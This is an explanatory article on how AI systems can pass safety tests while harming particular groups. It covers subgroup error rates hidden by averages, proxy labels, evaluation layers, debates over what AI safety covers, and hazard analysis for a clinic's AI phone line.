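# Harms to groups and communities from AI systems that pass safety tests

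## What safety tests certify and whom they can miss

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, select patients for extra care, transcribe speech and answer questions from the public. Somebody usually tests such a system for safety before it goes into use. A safety test is a defined procedure with a pass mark that the system must meet to be released or to stay in use. The pass mark might be a maximum error rate, or a limit on how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions.

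A system can pass its safety tests and still do harm. Distributional harm falls more heavily on some groups than on others, whatever the average result, as when a speech recogniser works for most callers but fails speakers of one dialect. Community-level harm affects a group or place as a whole and can't be detected by examining decisions one at a time. For example, if a navigation app gives every driver the quickest route, and that route runs down one quiet street, the traffic becomes a problem for the residents even though every route was correct.

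Researchers also sort harms to groups by what people suffer. Allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or resource, as when a health algorithm refers too few Black patients for extra help. Quality-of-service harm is worse service, as when face-analysis software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. Representational harm is a demeaning or distorted portrayal, as when a system captions a photograph of a group of people "these smell bad", an example from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses these names in a survey of AI research and adds surveillance and policing as a further kind.

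### Tests, standards, conformity assessments and audits

When a seller calls a system "certified", the word can refer to several procedures, and they certify different things.

A passed safety test certifies only that one version of a system reached a set mark on particular test cases. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind break a directed evaluation into steps. Evaluators pick a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into an observable quantity, measure it, and judge the result against some idea of what is good, fair or safe enough. The measurement cannot show whether they chose the right target, and the result doesn't cover harms that nobody picked as targets.

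A standard is a published document that sets out requirements or methods. A product that follows a standard meets its requirements, but those may not be the right requirements for the people the product will affect. In the European Union, products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has cited that standard.

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), a student paper, describes the steps the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The provider, the organisation that builds or sells the system, must continually identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate their likelihood, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. After the assessment, the provider registers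 the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity, and may then sell it. Authorities then monitor the market, and deployers, the organisations that use the system, report serious incidents. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again.

An audit is a documented examination of a system against stated criteria, by its maker, its customer or an outsider. Weidinger and colleagues note that a safety audit may cover a company's governance structures and existing documentation as well as test results. So if the criteria don't include group differences, an auditor can give a well-run company a clean report on a system that nobody has tested for such differences.

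All of these procedures depend on criteria chosen earlier. Fry cites the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who list five tasks for any risk-based regulator. One is to define who or what is at risk. If the regulator answers "the public" without dividing it into groups, a system can satisfy every later step while one group fares badly.

### How a pass and a harm coexist

Suppose a benefits office buys a system that decides claims, and the system passes its safety test if it errs in at most 5% of cases. It errs in 3% of cases for group A, who are 90% of the claimants, and in 20% of cases for group B, who are the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%, so it passes. Out of every 1,000 claimants, 47 get a wrong decision, and 20 of those 47 (43%) are in group B.

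The result depends heavily on the mix of people. If *p* is group B's share of the claimants, the overall error rate is 3% + 17% × *p*, and the same system with the same faults gives these results:

| Group B's share of the people tested | Overall error rate | Result against a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | Pass |
| 10% | 4.7% | Pass |
| 12% | 5.04% | Fail |
| 50% | 11.5% | Fail |

An average also protects smaller groups less. If group B made up a tenth of the claimants, its error rate could rise to 23% before the system failed. If group B made up less than about 2%, the system could decide all of group B's claims wrongly and still pass.

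Here the average hides one group's results. The direct remedy is subgroup testing, which reports results for each group as well as for everyone together. It would have shown the office the 20% immediately.

Subgroup testing does not help, however, when the people in the test differ from the people the system will affect. A tester who recruits only from group A measures a 3% error rate and has no results for group B. Similarly, if the office moves the system to a town where half the claimants belong to group B, the error rate there is 11.5%, but the certificate still lists 4.7%. This mismatch can come from non-inclusive data, in which some of the people the system will affect are absent, rare or wrongly labelled, or from outdated data, which records populations, practices or rules that have since changed. A well-known medical example is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood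 oxygen less accurately on dark skin.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Developers often have no record of what they want to predict, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. If the label for how ill patients are is the money spent on them, a system can predict spending accurately and pass the test, yet underestimate how ill people are if hospitals spent less on them for the same illness. Checking the results by group against the same label would not reveal the error, because the label understates how ill that group is.

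Tests for bias can also be too narrow. Among the 83 evaluations of representational harm that Weidinger and colleagues collected in 2023, 17% dealt with stereotypes linking men and women to occupations. Several of the benchmarks for discrimination tested only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out disability, age, religion, nationality and social class. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls general ability scores "a poor proxy for human impact", since models with comparable scores can lead to different outcomes for different users.

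Finally, a harm may appear only in use or only in aggregate. Staff at the benefits office might check the system's refusals for some claimants and accept them unchecked for others. A test of the software alone would miss this difference because it arises from the office's routine. Long conversations raise a related difficulty. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites evidence that tests with a single question and answer may not reliably predict how a model behaves over a long exchange, although that evidence concerns task performance, not effects on people. Aggregate harms, like the traffic in the quiet street, can be too small in each case for anyone to notice but still matter a good deal once a system is widely used.

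### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues proposed organising tests in a way that covers these last harms. They borrowed from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how danger arises from interactions between parts and people, and divided evaluation into three layers, each adding context to the one before.

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. Testers can check at this layer whether a model reproduces stereotypes or performs worse when people write to it in another language. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works equally well for different users and whether they come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, labour markets or the natural environment, on any scale from a national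 economy to a single clinic or the water supply near a data centre.

Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output, so evaluators need studies with people to find out. Whether public trust in the news suffers also depends on other factors, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions. Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time.

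*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) also uses the layers to divide responsibility for testing. Model developers are mainly responsible for testing capability, companies that build applications and designated public authorities for human interaction, and wider public stakeholders for systemic impact. This division is sensible, but it gives the organisations with the best access to the model the least responsibility for systemic impact, and the people best placed to see community-level harm may have no access to the model at all.

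In October 2023, Weidinger and Isaac reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations they had found for generative AI dealt with capability (the innermost layer), 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. The research team and its reviewers had listed every evaluation they knew of that had already been applied to a generative system, then sorted the list by layer. The percentages therefore describe the published methods known to one well-informed group at that time, not how much or how well companies tested their systems.

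Nobody seems to have repeated that count since. The nearest newer survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), leaves out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so it cannot show whether the outer two layers have grown. It does show how much developers disclose about the inner layer. The researchers scored 186 developers' reports released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about seven topics. Scores ran from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The method probably explains part of that gap, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it omitted.

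Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67 for reporting on differences in performance between groups, the topic closest to distributional harm. A score of 1 means a vague mention without details. The average score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. Some quarters include only a handful of models, so the averages fluctuate, but Reuel and colleagues also found the decline when they compared successive models from the same developer. One developer they interviewed said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the present political climate.

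### The dispute over what "AI safety" should cover

Researchers disagree about whether these harms belong to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast this broad definition with a common habit of reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, such as AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon.

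People who prioritise preventing catastrophe usually argue from the size of the stakes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in 2023 that digital intelligence overtaking people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the same year that after extinction, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote both men to criticise them. The safety researcher Richard Ngo, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, wrote in 2020 that humanity might "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future".

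If such an outcome has a more than negligible probability, that is a strong reason to spend a great deal on preventing it, but a much weaker reason for a benefits office not to test how its claims system treats different groups. That test takes no one away from work on biological weapons.

Another, more modest case for a separate focus rests on division of labour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, explains in the foreword that high uncertainty in this area makes rigorous analysis "especially valuable", and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 edition still has chapters on labour markets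 and human autonomy, so its scope extends well beyond extinction.

The British government gave a similar reason when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release of 14 February 2025, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He also said that his department "addresses these issues in other places", including a funding competition for work on bias.

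The word "always" is open to question. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023, its remit, according to The Independent, ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In the newspaper's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the scope. Dividing the labour works only if someone else covers bias, and the decline in developers' reporting on bias is a reason to check that someone does.

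Critics of the broad definition worry that a field covering every harm will neglect the worst ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it was expected to reduce harm the most. They imagine a research community that ranks every project by expected harm reduction, which would do well almost by definition. Real funders may not be able to compare a bias audit with a study of machine deception on a single scale. Their argument that different harms share causes is more persuasive. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

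Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of the collaborations between authors in 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or ethics stayed within one field. They describe a complaint from each side. People in ethics say that speculation about catastrophe draws money and attention away from harms that are already happening, and people in safety say that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The second complaint has some force, but it applies poorly to group testing, because an error rate for each group is about as specific as an engineering requirement gets.

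The choice of scope matters in practice because leading developers' safety frameworks describe which risks would make them act. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold that would trigger safeguards when a model works worse for one racial group. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object more generally to treating risk as a property of a model. They argue that this shifts responsibility to the laboratories and technical experts who evaluate models, and that questions of rights and accountability are then overlooked.

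Silva and Oduro also tried to measure scope in published research. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second pass with longer instructions checked the ethics and safety classes and coded what each abstract contained. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

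Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 94% relied on automated metrics, while roughly 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in use and 0.4% audited a system. These last three figures are consistent with the imbalance between layers in the 2023 count, although they describe research papers, not evaluations. Safety measures can also harm groups. Several papers in the collection found that filters and training meant to reduce toxic language disadvantage speakers of African American English, and they presented this as a matter of ethics.

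The figure of 8 is based on abstracts, so it may miss safety papers that compared results by race but didn't mention it in their abstracts. The study also doesn't cover journals, workshops, preprints or companies' unpublished tests. The coding held up fairly well. A second language model agreed closely with the original coding on which papers named Black communities, but less well on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper. One author judged 131 cases where the two models disagreed and sided with the original coding in 96.

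The definition of safety matters more than the coding errors. Silva and Oduro deliberately used the narrow sense found in developers' frameworks, and their rules place most work on social bias in language models under ethics. They acknowledge that this sorting produces part of their result, and they offer other measures that they consider independent of it. The count of 8 is not fully independent, because most papers on racial bias had already been classified as ethics. Two other measures are better. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the language of safety. None of the 91 safety papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations treated race as a substantial topic, although that category expressly includes biased outputs.

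The field looks different under a broader definition of safety. Some of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety also appear in the newer collection. Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% of these under safety and most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, also found research on a wide range of risks and disputed the idea that the field is chiefly about extinction. Even in Silva and Oduro's narrow class, only 28 papers dealt with AI control, deception by models, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Most of the others tried to understand, attack or train models.

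The counts also give little support to the claim that safety research has displaced research on group harm. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, staying at 5% to 7% of the total, and race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69. Funding and political attention may still have shifted, but a count of conference papers does not measure either.

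## Choosing the groups and harms to test for

The people testing a system have to decide which groups' results to compare and which harms to look for. They should write down this decision, called the scope of the test, before anyone examines data, because a team that has already seen the results can drop an inconvenient group or choose a flattering comparison without realizing it. Safety engineers have a well-tried method for setting the scope, which starts with what people could lose and considers the technology later.

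### From losses to controls

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a guide to system-theoretic process analysis, a hazard analysis method for complex systems such as aircraft. In this method, a loss means losing something that a stakeholder values and considers unacceptable to lose, such as a life or private information. Stakeholders name the losses before the analysis begins, and the analysts record any losses they leave out of the analysis.

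A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, and the loss is the deaths that follow if the wind blows towards a town. Engineers can control the release but not the wind. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to tie each hazard to the losses it can cause, to keep the list to about seven to ten, and to avoid the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. "Biased" has the same defect. A tester can count how often the system ends an older person's call without recording a request, but can't measure "the system is biased against older callers".

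A hazard such as "a call ends without a recorded request" can be reworded as a constraint that rules it out, "every call must end with a recorded request". A second constraint states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Controls that enforce these constraints can be changes to software, staff routines or a regulator's rules.

The handbook's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators. A test for group harm needs a fuller list of the people exposed to each hazard, including those who never use the system. Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' body in England, surveyed 227 people for *Accessing GP services in Rotherham*, and deaf people objected that they could not use telephone appointments. If a clinic gives out most of its appointments by phone, software that answers the phone affects deaf patients even though they never use it.

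The analysis has to cover the whole service because every part can meet its specification while the service fails. Suppose a clinic uses software to transcribe each caller's words, sort the call by urgency and queue it for staff to ring back. The transcriber gets 95% of words right, the sorter puts any call it can't classify in the routine queue, and staff ring routine callers back within four hours. All three parts meet their specifications. A man with slurred speech from an earlier stroke rings with symptoms of a second one. The transcript is gibberish, so the sorter puts his call in the routine queue and he waits four hours for staff to ring back.

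*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues from the history of industrial disasters that harm of this kind is a normal possibility in complex systems. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) Engineers usually check components against specifications under assumed conditions, which doesn't establish how the components will behave together. One of the paper's examples is Chernobyl, where it says investigators found no specific component failure. Many accounts blame the reactor's design, which fits the argument because parts can match a specification that is itself wrong. The paper's AI example is the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy label for illness. The algorithm's developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that the label concealed it.

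Accident investigators work backwards from a known loss, so a tester can't use this history to predict which interactions will matter. Kroll and colleagues also accept that component tests are necessary. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe a workable division between tests of the whole system, which make it easier to find differences that will lead directly to harm, and tests of components, which make it easier to find the causes.

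Controls on one component can prevent less harm than expected for the same reason. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the example of Hurricane Katrina. The response focused on the broken levee and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. The essay recommends starting from harms and tracing them back to hazards, whereas AI developers often start from a hazard in the model.

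*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) discussed engineering methods with machine learning practitioners and found reason to think that teams could adapt the methods to social and ethical risks. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) has since tried one on recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Two researchers mapped each hiring process with help from staff, looked for hazards throughout it, and rated each hazard's impact and likelihood. They found hazards in up to 27% of a process's elements. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies, such as independent review, were appropriate. Their agreement is weak evidence, because rejected applicants might have named other hazards.

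The ratings can also understate risks to small groups. Broccia and colleagues rate likelihood from "rare" to "systemic" within the whole process. Suppose the clinic's system fails on every call from people with slurred speech, who make 1 call in 200. An analyst considering all calls might rate the hazard "rare", which gives a medium risk when the impact is high. For those callers the hazard is "systemic", so the same table gives a critical risk. Analysts should therefore rate likelihood separately for each exposed group.

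### Which groups to compare

Many testers start from legal categories such as race, sex and disability. A difference between these groups may be unlawful and may compound an existing injustice. But somebody has to assign people to the categories. Barocas and colleagues point out that official records can conflict with how people describe themselves, and that guessing a person's race or gender from appearance can be inaccurate and demeaning. The categories also leave out some causes of failure, such as a Yorkshire accent, which British equality law does not cover.

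Testers can also choose groups by known causes of failure, such as skin tone for a camera or accent for a speech recogniser. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a study of clinical speech recognition in India, reports that Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found nearly twice the error rate for African American speakers as for white speakers in major commercial recognisers, and that Just and colleagues (2025) found more errors in clinical recordings of people born outside Germany than of those born there. Grouping by cause helps engineers see what to fix, but it doesn't show whether an ethnic group is worse off overall, so a tester who cares about that still needs to group people by ethnicity.

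How often people use a system also affects their risk of harm. If a system fails on 2% of calls, independently each time, a patient who rings twice a year has about a 4% chance of at least one failure. A patient with a long-term illness who rings 40 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. In practice failures aren't independent, because a system that can't follow someone's voice today probably won't follow it tomorrow.

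Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) records a case of this. Some family doctors in South Yorkshire use an AI receptionist called Emma, which struggles with the local accent and failed to understand one patient's answers in four calls. Reports from patients can also reveal hazards that testers might never think of if they work from legal categories such as disability. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, a woman recovering from a stroke changed practices after Emma repeatedly failed to understand her. Emma had also asked her to turn off speakerphone, which she relied on to manage the call one-handed because the stroke had affected her right side.

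Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. Complaints can therefore show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is, and they leave out patients who gave up without complaining. A sensible approach is to draw up the list from reports and known causes, check it against the legal categories for omissions, and set priorities by exposure.

Groups also overlap. The face-analysis software that did badly with darker-skinned women did better with women overall and with darker-skinned people overall, so testing each trait separately would have understated the problem. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five traits with three values each give 15 groups defined by one trait, 90 defined by two, and 243 defined by all five. Adding a sixth trait with three values would give 729 groups defined by all six.

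Many of those cells will be nearly empty. If each of the five traits has one value shared by a tenth of callers, and the traits are independent, one caller in 100,000 has all five of those values. A clinic that takes 50,000 calls a year would hear from such a person once every two years on average.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and can give conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which look for problems worth following up. Confirmatory evaluations are most feasible when they cover only a few groups. Evaluators can therefore commit to testing every group defined by a single trait, plus a handful of combinations for which someone can explain how the harm would arise, such as an accent combined with slurred speech. They can search the remaining combinations in an exploratory evaluation, but any problem they find needs a new test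 to confirm it.

### Choosing a comparison

The same results can look good or bad depending on what the tester compares them with. Suppose that a clinic's receptionists used to mistake some urgent calls for routine ones, and that its new system does so too:

| Callers | Urgent calls missed by receptionists | Urgent calls missed by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% of urgent calls) | 6% | 4% |
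| Group B (10% of urgent calls) | 9% | 12% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 4.8% |

The system misses urgent calls from group B three times as often as those from the best-served group. It does better than the receptionists on average, but worse than them for group B. Suppose, though, that the clinic can't hire receptionists, and that without the system 20% of urgent callers in both groups would give up in the queue. Even group B would then be better off with the system.

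A clinic deciding whether to switch needs to compare the system with its receptionists, and it must collect the receptionists' figures before switching, because it can't measure the old process afterwards. But the receptionists may not set a good standard. Healthwatch's *Barriers to accessing Primary Care Services for Rotherham residents* describes patients with limited English who felt rushed and had trouble booking appointments at all. A system could match that service and still be poor. The clinic may also overlook some of what its receptionists do. A receptionist sorting calls may notice that a caller is breathless, for example. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay disputes the idea that software can take over a human task and leave the rest of the system intact.

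Comparing a group with the best-served group can also mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities. If most of group B's urgent calls were about chest pain, which is easy to sort, and group A's were more varied, equal error rates could hide worse recognition of group B's speech. Comparing callers with the same symptoms would help reveal this problem.

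### What published measures cover

After choosing the hazards, groups and comparison, the tester needs measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. The team searched two large computing libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed citations and asked three experts for suggestions. At least two researchers screened each paper. The team extracted 791 measures from 257 papers and coded each by the main harm it indicates and the parts of a system it measures.

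| Main kind of harm | Share of the 791 measures | Part examined most often |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (such as lost privacy or control) | 29.2% | People's interaction with the output (49%) |
| Social system (large-scale effects) | 25.9% | Model (52%) |
| Allocative | 25.0% | Model (84%) |
| Representational | 13.1% | Model (80%) |
| Quality of service | 6.7% | Model or output (91%) |

Of all the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% people's interaction with the output and 16.2% the data (some assessed more than one). Of the 53 measures for quality of service, five assessed interaction and none assessed the full system. The social-system measures covered only environmental damage and whether people can understand a system, so they are of little use for assessing other harms to a community.

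The 6.7% probably understates the choice of measures for quality of service. Rismani and colleagues followed each paper's own description of the harm, so they could count a gap in error rates as allocative in one paper and as quality of service in another. Because they searched computing literature, they may also have missed measures that health services already use, such as waiting times. These limitations are less likely to explain why only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, or why no paper empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. For the clinic, a published measure of transcription errors is therefore a starting point, and the tester will have to work out separately whether patients got care in time.

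### A scope for the clinic's phone line

Return to the clinic whose software transcribes calls, sorts them and queues them. Patients and staff name two losses: a patient gets urgent care too late (L1), and a patient gives up seeking care (L2). The clinic then lists five hazards for the whole service:

- The service puts an urgent call in a slower queue (L1).
- The service ends a call without recording a request (L1, L2).
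- The service rejects the way a patient has to use the phone (L1, L2).
- The service rings back in a way that the patient can't use (L1, L2).
- The service gives out the day's appointments before patients who don't phone can ask for one (L1, L2).

The people exposed include callers, relatives who ring on someone's behalf, deaf patients, and people who have stopped ringing. Call logs contain nothing about the last two groups, so the clinic has to start from its list of registered patients. It should already know something about their needs because, as The Next Web notes, an NHS rule from 2016, the Accessible Information Standard, requires practices to find out how each patient needs to communicate and to meet that need.

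In the Caribbean, callers under acute stress tend to shift towards more creole-heavy speech, which speech recognisers handle worst. *TRIDENT* (2025) is a design for emergency lines that addresses this problem. Tests that use recordings of calm volunteers would miss this shift. Staff reading from scripts also make poor test callers, because patients' answers tend to be shorter and more hesitant than clinicians' speech, according to *ASR Under the Stethoscope*.

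The most important control is to pass a call to a person whenever the software can't understand it, instead of treating it as routine. *TRIDENT* similarly gives dispatchers structured information that remains useful when transcription fails. The clinic needs to test this control too, since the software can misunderstand a call with high confidence and never trigger it. The scope should also specify the settings in use. Healthwatch Doncaster found that some surgeries reported better access with an AI receptionist while others had stopped using it, and attributed the difference largely to how practices set it up and supported it.

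The clinic chooses its receptionists' results from the month before the switch as its main comparison, and the best-served group as its second. Its scope then looks like this:

| Group | Hazard | Measure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers with a strong local accent | Call ends without a recorded request | Share of calls with no recorded request | Call logs, and test calls by patients who describe their own accent |
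| Callers whose speech an illness has changed | Urgent call goes to a slower queue | Share of urgent calls sorted too low | Test calls by people with such conditions, with nurses judging urgency independently |
| Callers with limited English | Urgent call goes to a slower queue | Share of urgent calls sorted too low | Recorded calls, checked in interviews in the caller's first language |
| Callers in acute distress, by accent | Urgent call goes to a slower queue | Share sorted too low, compared with calm callers | Real urgent calls, used with consent |
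| Callers who need speakerphone | Service rejects the call | Share of speakerphone calls completed | Trials on patients' own phones |
| Patients who ring often | Call ends without a recorded request | Share with at least one failed call in a year | Logs linked by patient |
| Deaf patients | Service rings back by voice | Share of replies in a format the patient can use | Communication needs on file, matched to replies |
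| Patients who don't phone or have stopped phoning | Callers take the day's appointments | Wait for an appointment, by booking route | Appointment records and a survey of all registered patients |

### When to stop, and whom to ask

A critic could object that this list has no natural end. The clinic could add people with stammers, children who call on behalf of their parents, callers on poor mobile connections, and every combination of these. A participant in a focus group on Broccia and colleagues' method asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" No checklist can guarantee that testers will find such biases.

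The clinic can still limit its list by adding a group only when someone can name a hazard and give a reason to expect that it affects the group more, or when members of the group report a problem. It can record the groups it considered and left out, and set a date to review the list. It can also use controls that don't require a complete list. Passing every unintelligible call to a person helps callers who stammer even if nobody thought of stammers, and staff can find groups to add by listening to a sample of failed calls. The objection is a good reason not to present a finished scope as proof that no group is at risk, but it doesn't justify testing no groups.

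An organisation can ask affected people what to test in order to legitimise a decision it has already made. Kroll and colleagues call this "pseudo-participation" and cite evidence that it is common. Kallina and colleagues (2025) found that companies in the US AI industry mostly used consultation to extract commercially relevant concerns, usually began it late in development and rarely included affected people who weren't users. Appointing an official critic is no substitute for consulting affected people, because experiments on teams have found that dissent has limited effect when colleagues regard it as a formality.

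Participation can work when participants have power. Kroll and colleagues describe ORES, a Wikipedia project in which community members could test early versions of models, adjust their settings and relabel the training data. A clinic could give patients comparable influence by consulting them before it signs a contract, agreeing in advance which findings would stop the launch, and publishing what it changed in response. Patients could also commission their own audit.

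Barocas and colleagues note that a dataset recording who belongs to which group can itself be harmful, and that people may object to an evaluation regardless of its benefits. A patient might reasonably refuse to have a recording of her voice labelled "stroke". The clinic could then rely on volunteers who make test calls, and accept a less certain result for that group.

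## Checking whom the training data leaves out

Once testers have chosen their groups, they can look for those groups in the training data, even before the system is finished. If a later test shows that the system works badly for one group, this check can also explain why. The explanation matters because different faults in the data need different repairs.

### Why training favours large groups

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to make its average loss as small as possible. Loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and in the simplest case it is just the error rate. For a dataset with *k* groups, the average loss is

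*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*L*ₖ

where each *w* is a group's share of the examples and each *L* on the right is the average loss for that group.

Each group's loss therefore counts in proportion to its share of the training examples. Suppose group A supplies 99% of the examples and group B 1%. If a change to the model cuts group A's error rate by 0.1 percentage points but raises group B's by 5 points, the average error rate changes by −0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = −0.049 points. The average falls, so training pushes the model towards that change. If a group supplies no examples, its weight is zero, and the model can fail completely on that group without raising the average.

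Small groups also do worse when the model doesn't have to trade one group off against another, because it has fewer examples of them to learn from. Suppose each group's error rate follows the curve

error = 5% + 1/√*n*

where *n* is the number of examples from that group and 5% is the error that no amount of data would remove. With 90,000 examples, group A has an error rate of about 5.3%. With 1,000, group B has about 8.2%. The average over all 91,000 is 5.4%, which is almost the same as group A's.

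This curve assumes that a model learns little about group B from other groups' examples. In practice, it learns a good deal about lungs or skin from everyone's examples, so the gap is usually smaller. The assumption is most realistic where the signs of disease differ between groups, as redness does on light and dark skin.

A developer who watches only the average error rate has little reason to close the gap. Another 10,000 examples from group B would cut that group's error rate from 8.2% to about 6.0%, while another 10,000 from group A would cut group A's by only 0.02 percentage points. But if users are split between the groups in the same proportions as the data, either purchase would lower the average by about 0.02 points. If examples from group B cost twice as much to collect, the same money would buy 20,000 from group A, which would lower the average by about 0.03 points.

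### Four faults with different remedies

Rarity is only one way in which data can fail a group:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the learning curve | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are absent | People with impaired mobility can't reach the appointments that decide who enters a trial | Nobody can measure the group's error | Collect data, or don't offer the system for that group |
| People are present but rare | 1,000 examples out of 91,000 | Error is high but falls as *n* grows | Collect more data |
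| Features are less accurate for some people | Pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin | The 5% floor is higher for that group | Use better instruments or different inputs |
| The label is a proxy | Spending stands in for illness | The curve tracks the wrong error | Change the label |

The mobility and oximeter examples come from *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024). They also note that preparing the data can hide or remove people. A curator may merge a small ethnic group into "other", or delete patients who don't fit a binary gender category.

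Buying more data wastes money when the problem isn't a shortage of data. If poor instruments raise group B's error floor (the lowest error rate that more data can reach) from 5% to 9%, its error rate will be 9.3% even with 90,000 examples. With only 1,000 accurate examples, it would be 8.2%.

### When spending stands in for illness

The best-known proxy label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, where they could see its inputs, its scores and patients' later outcomes. They examined data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013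 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients had costs of $4,995.

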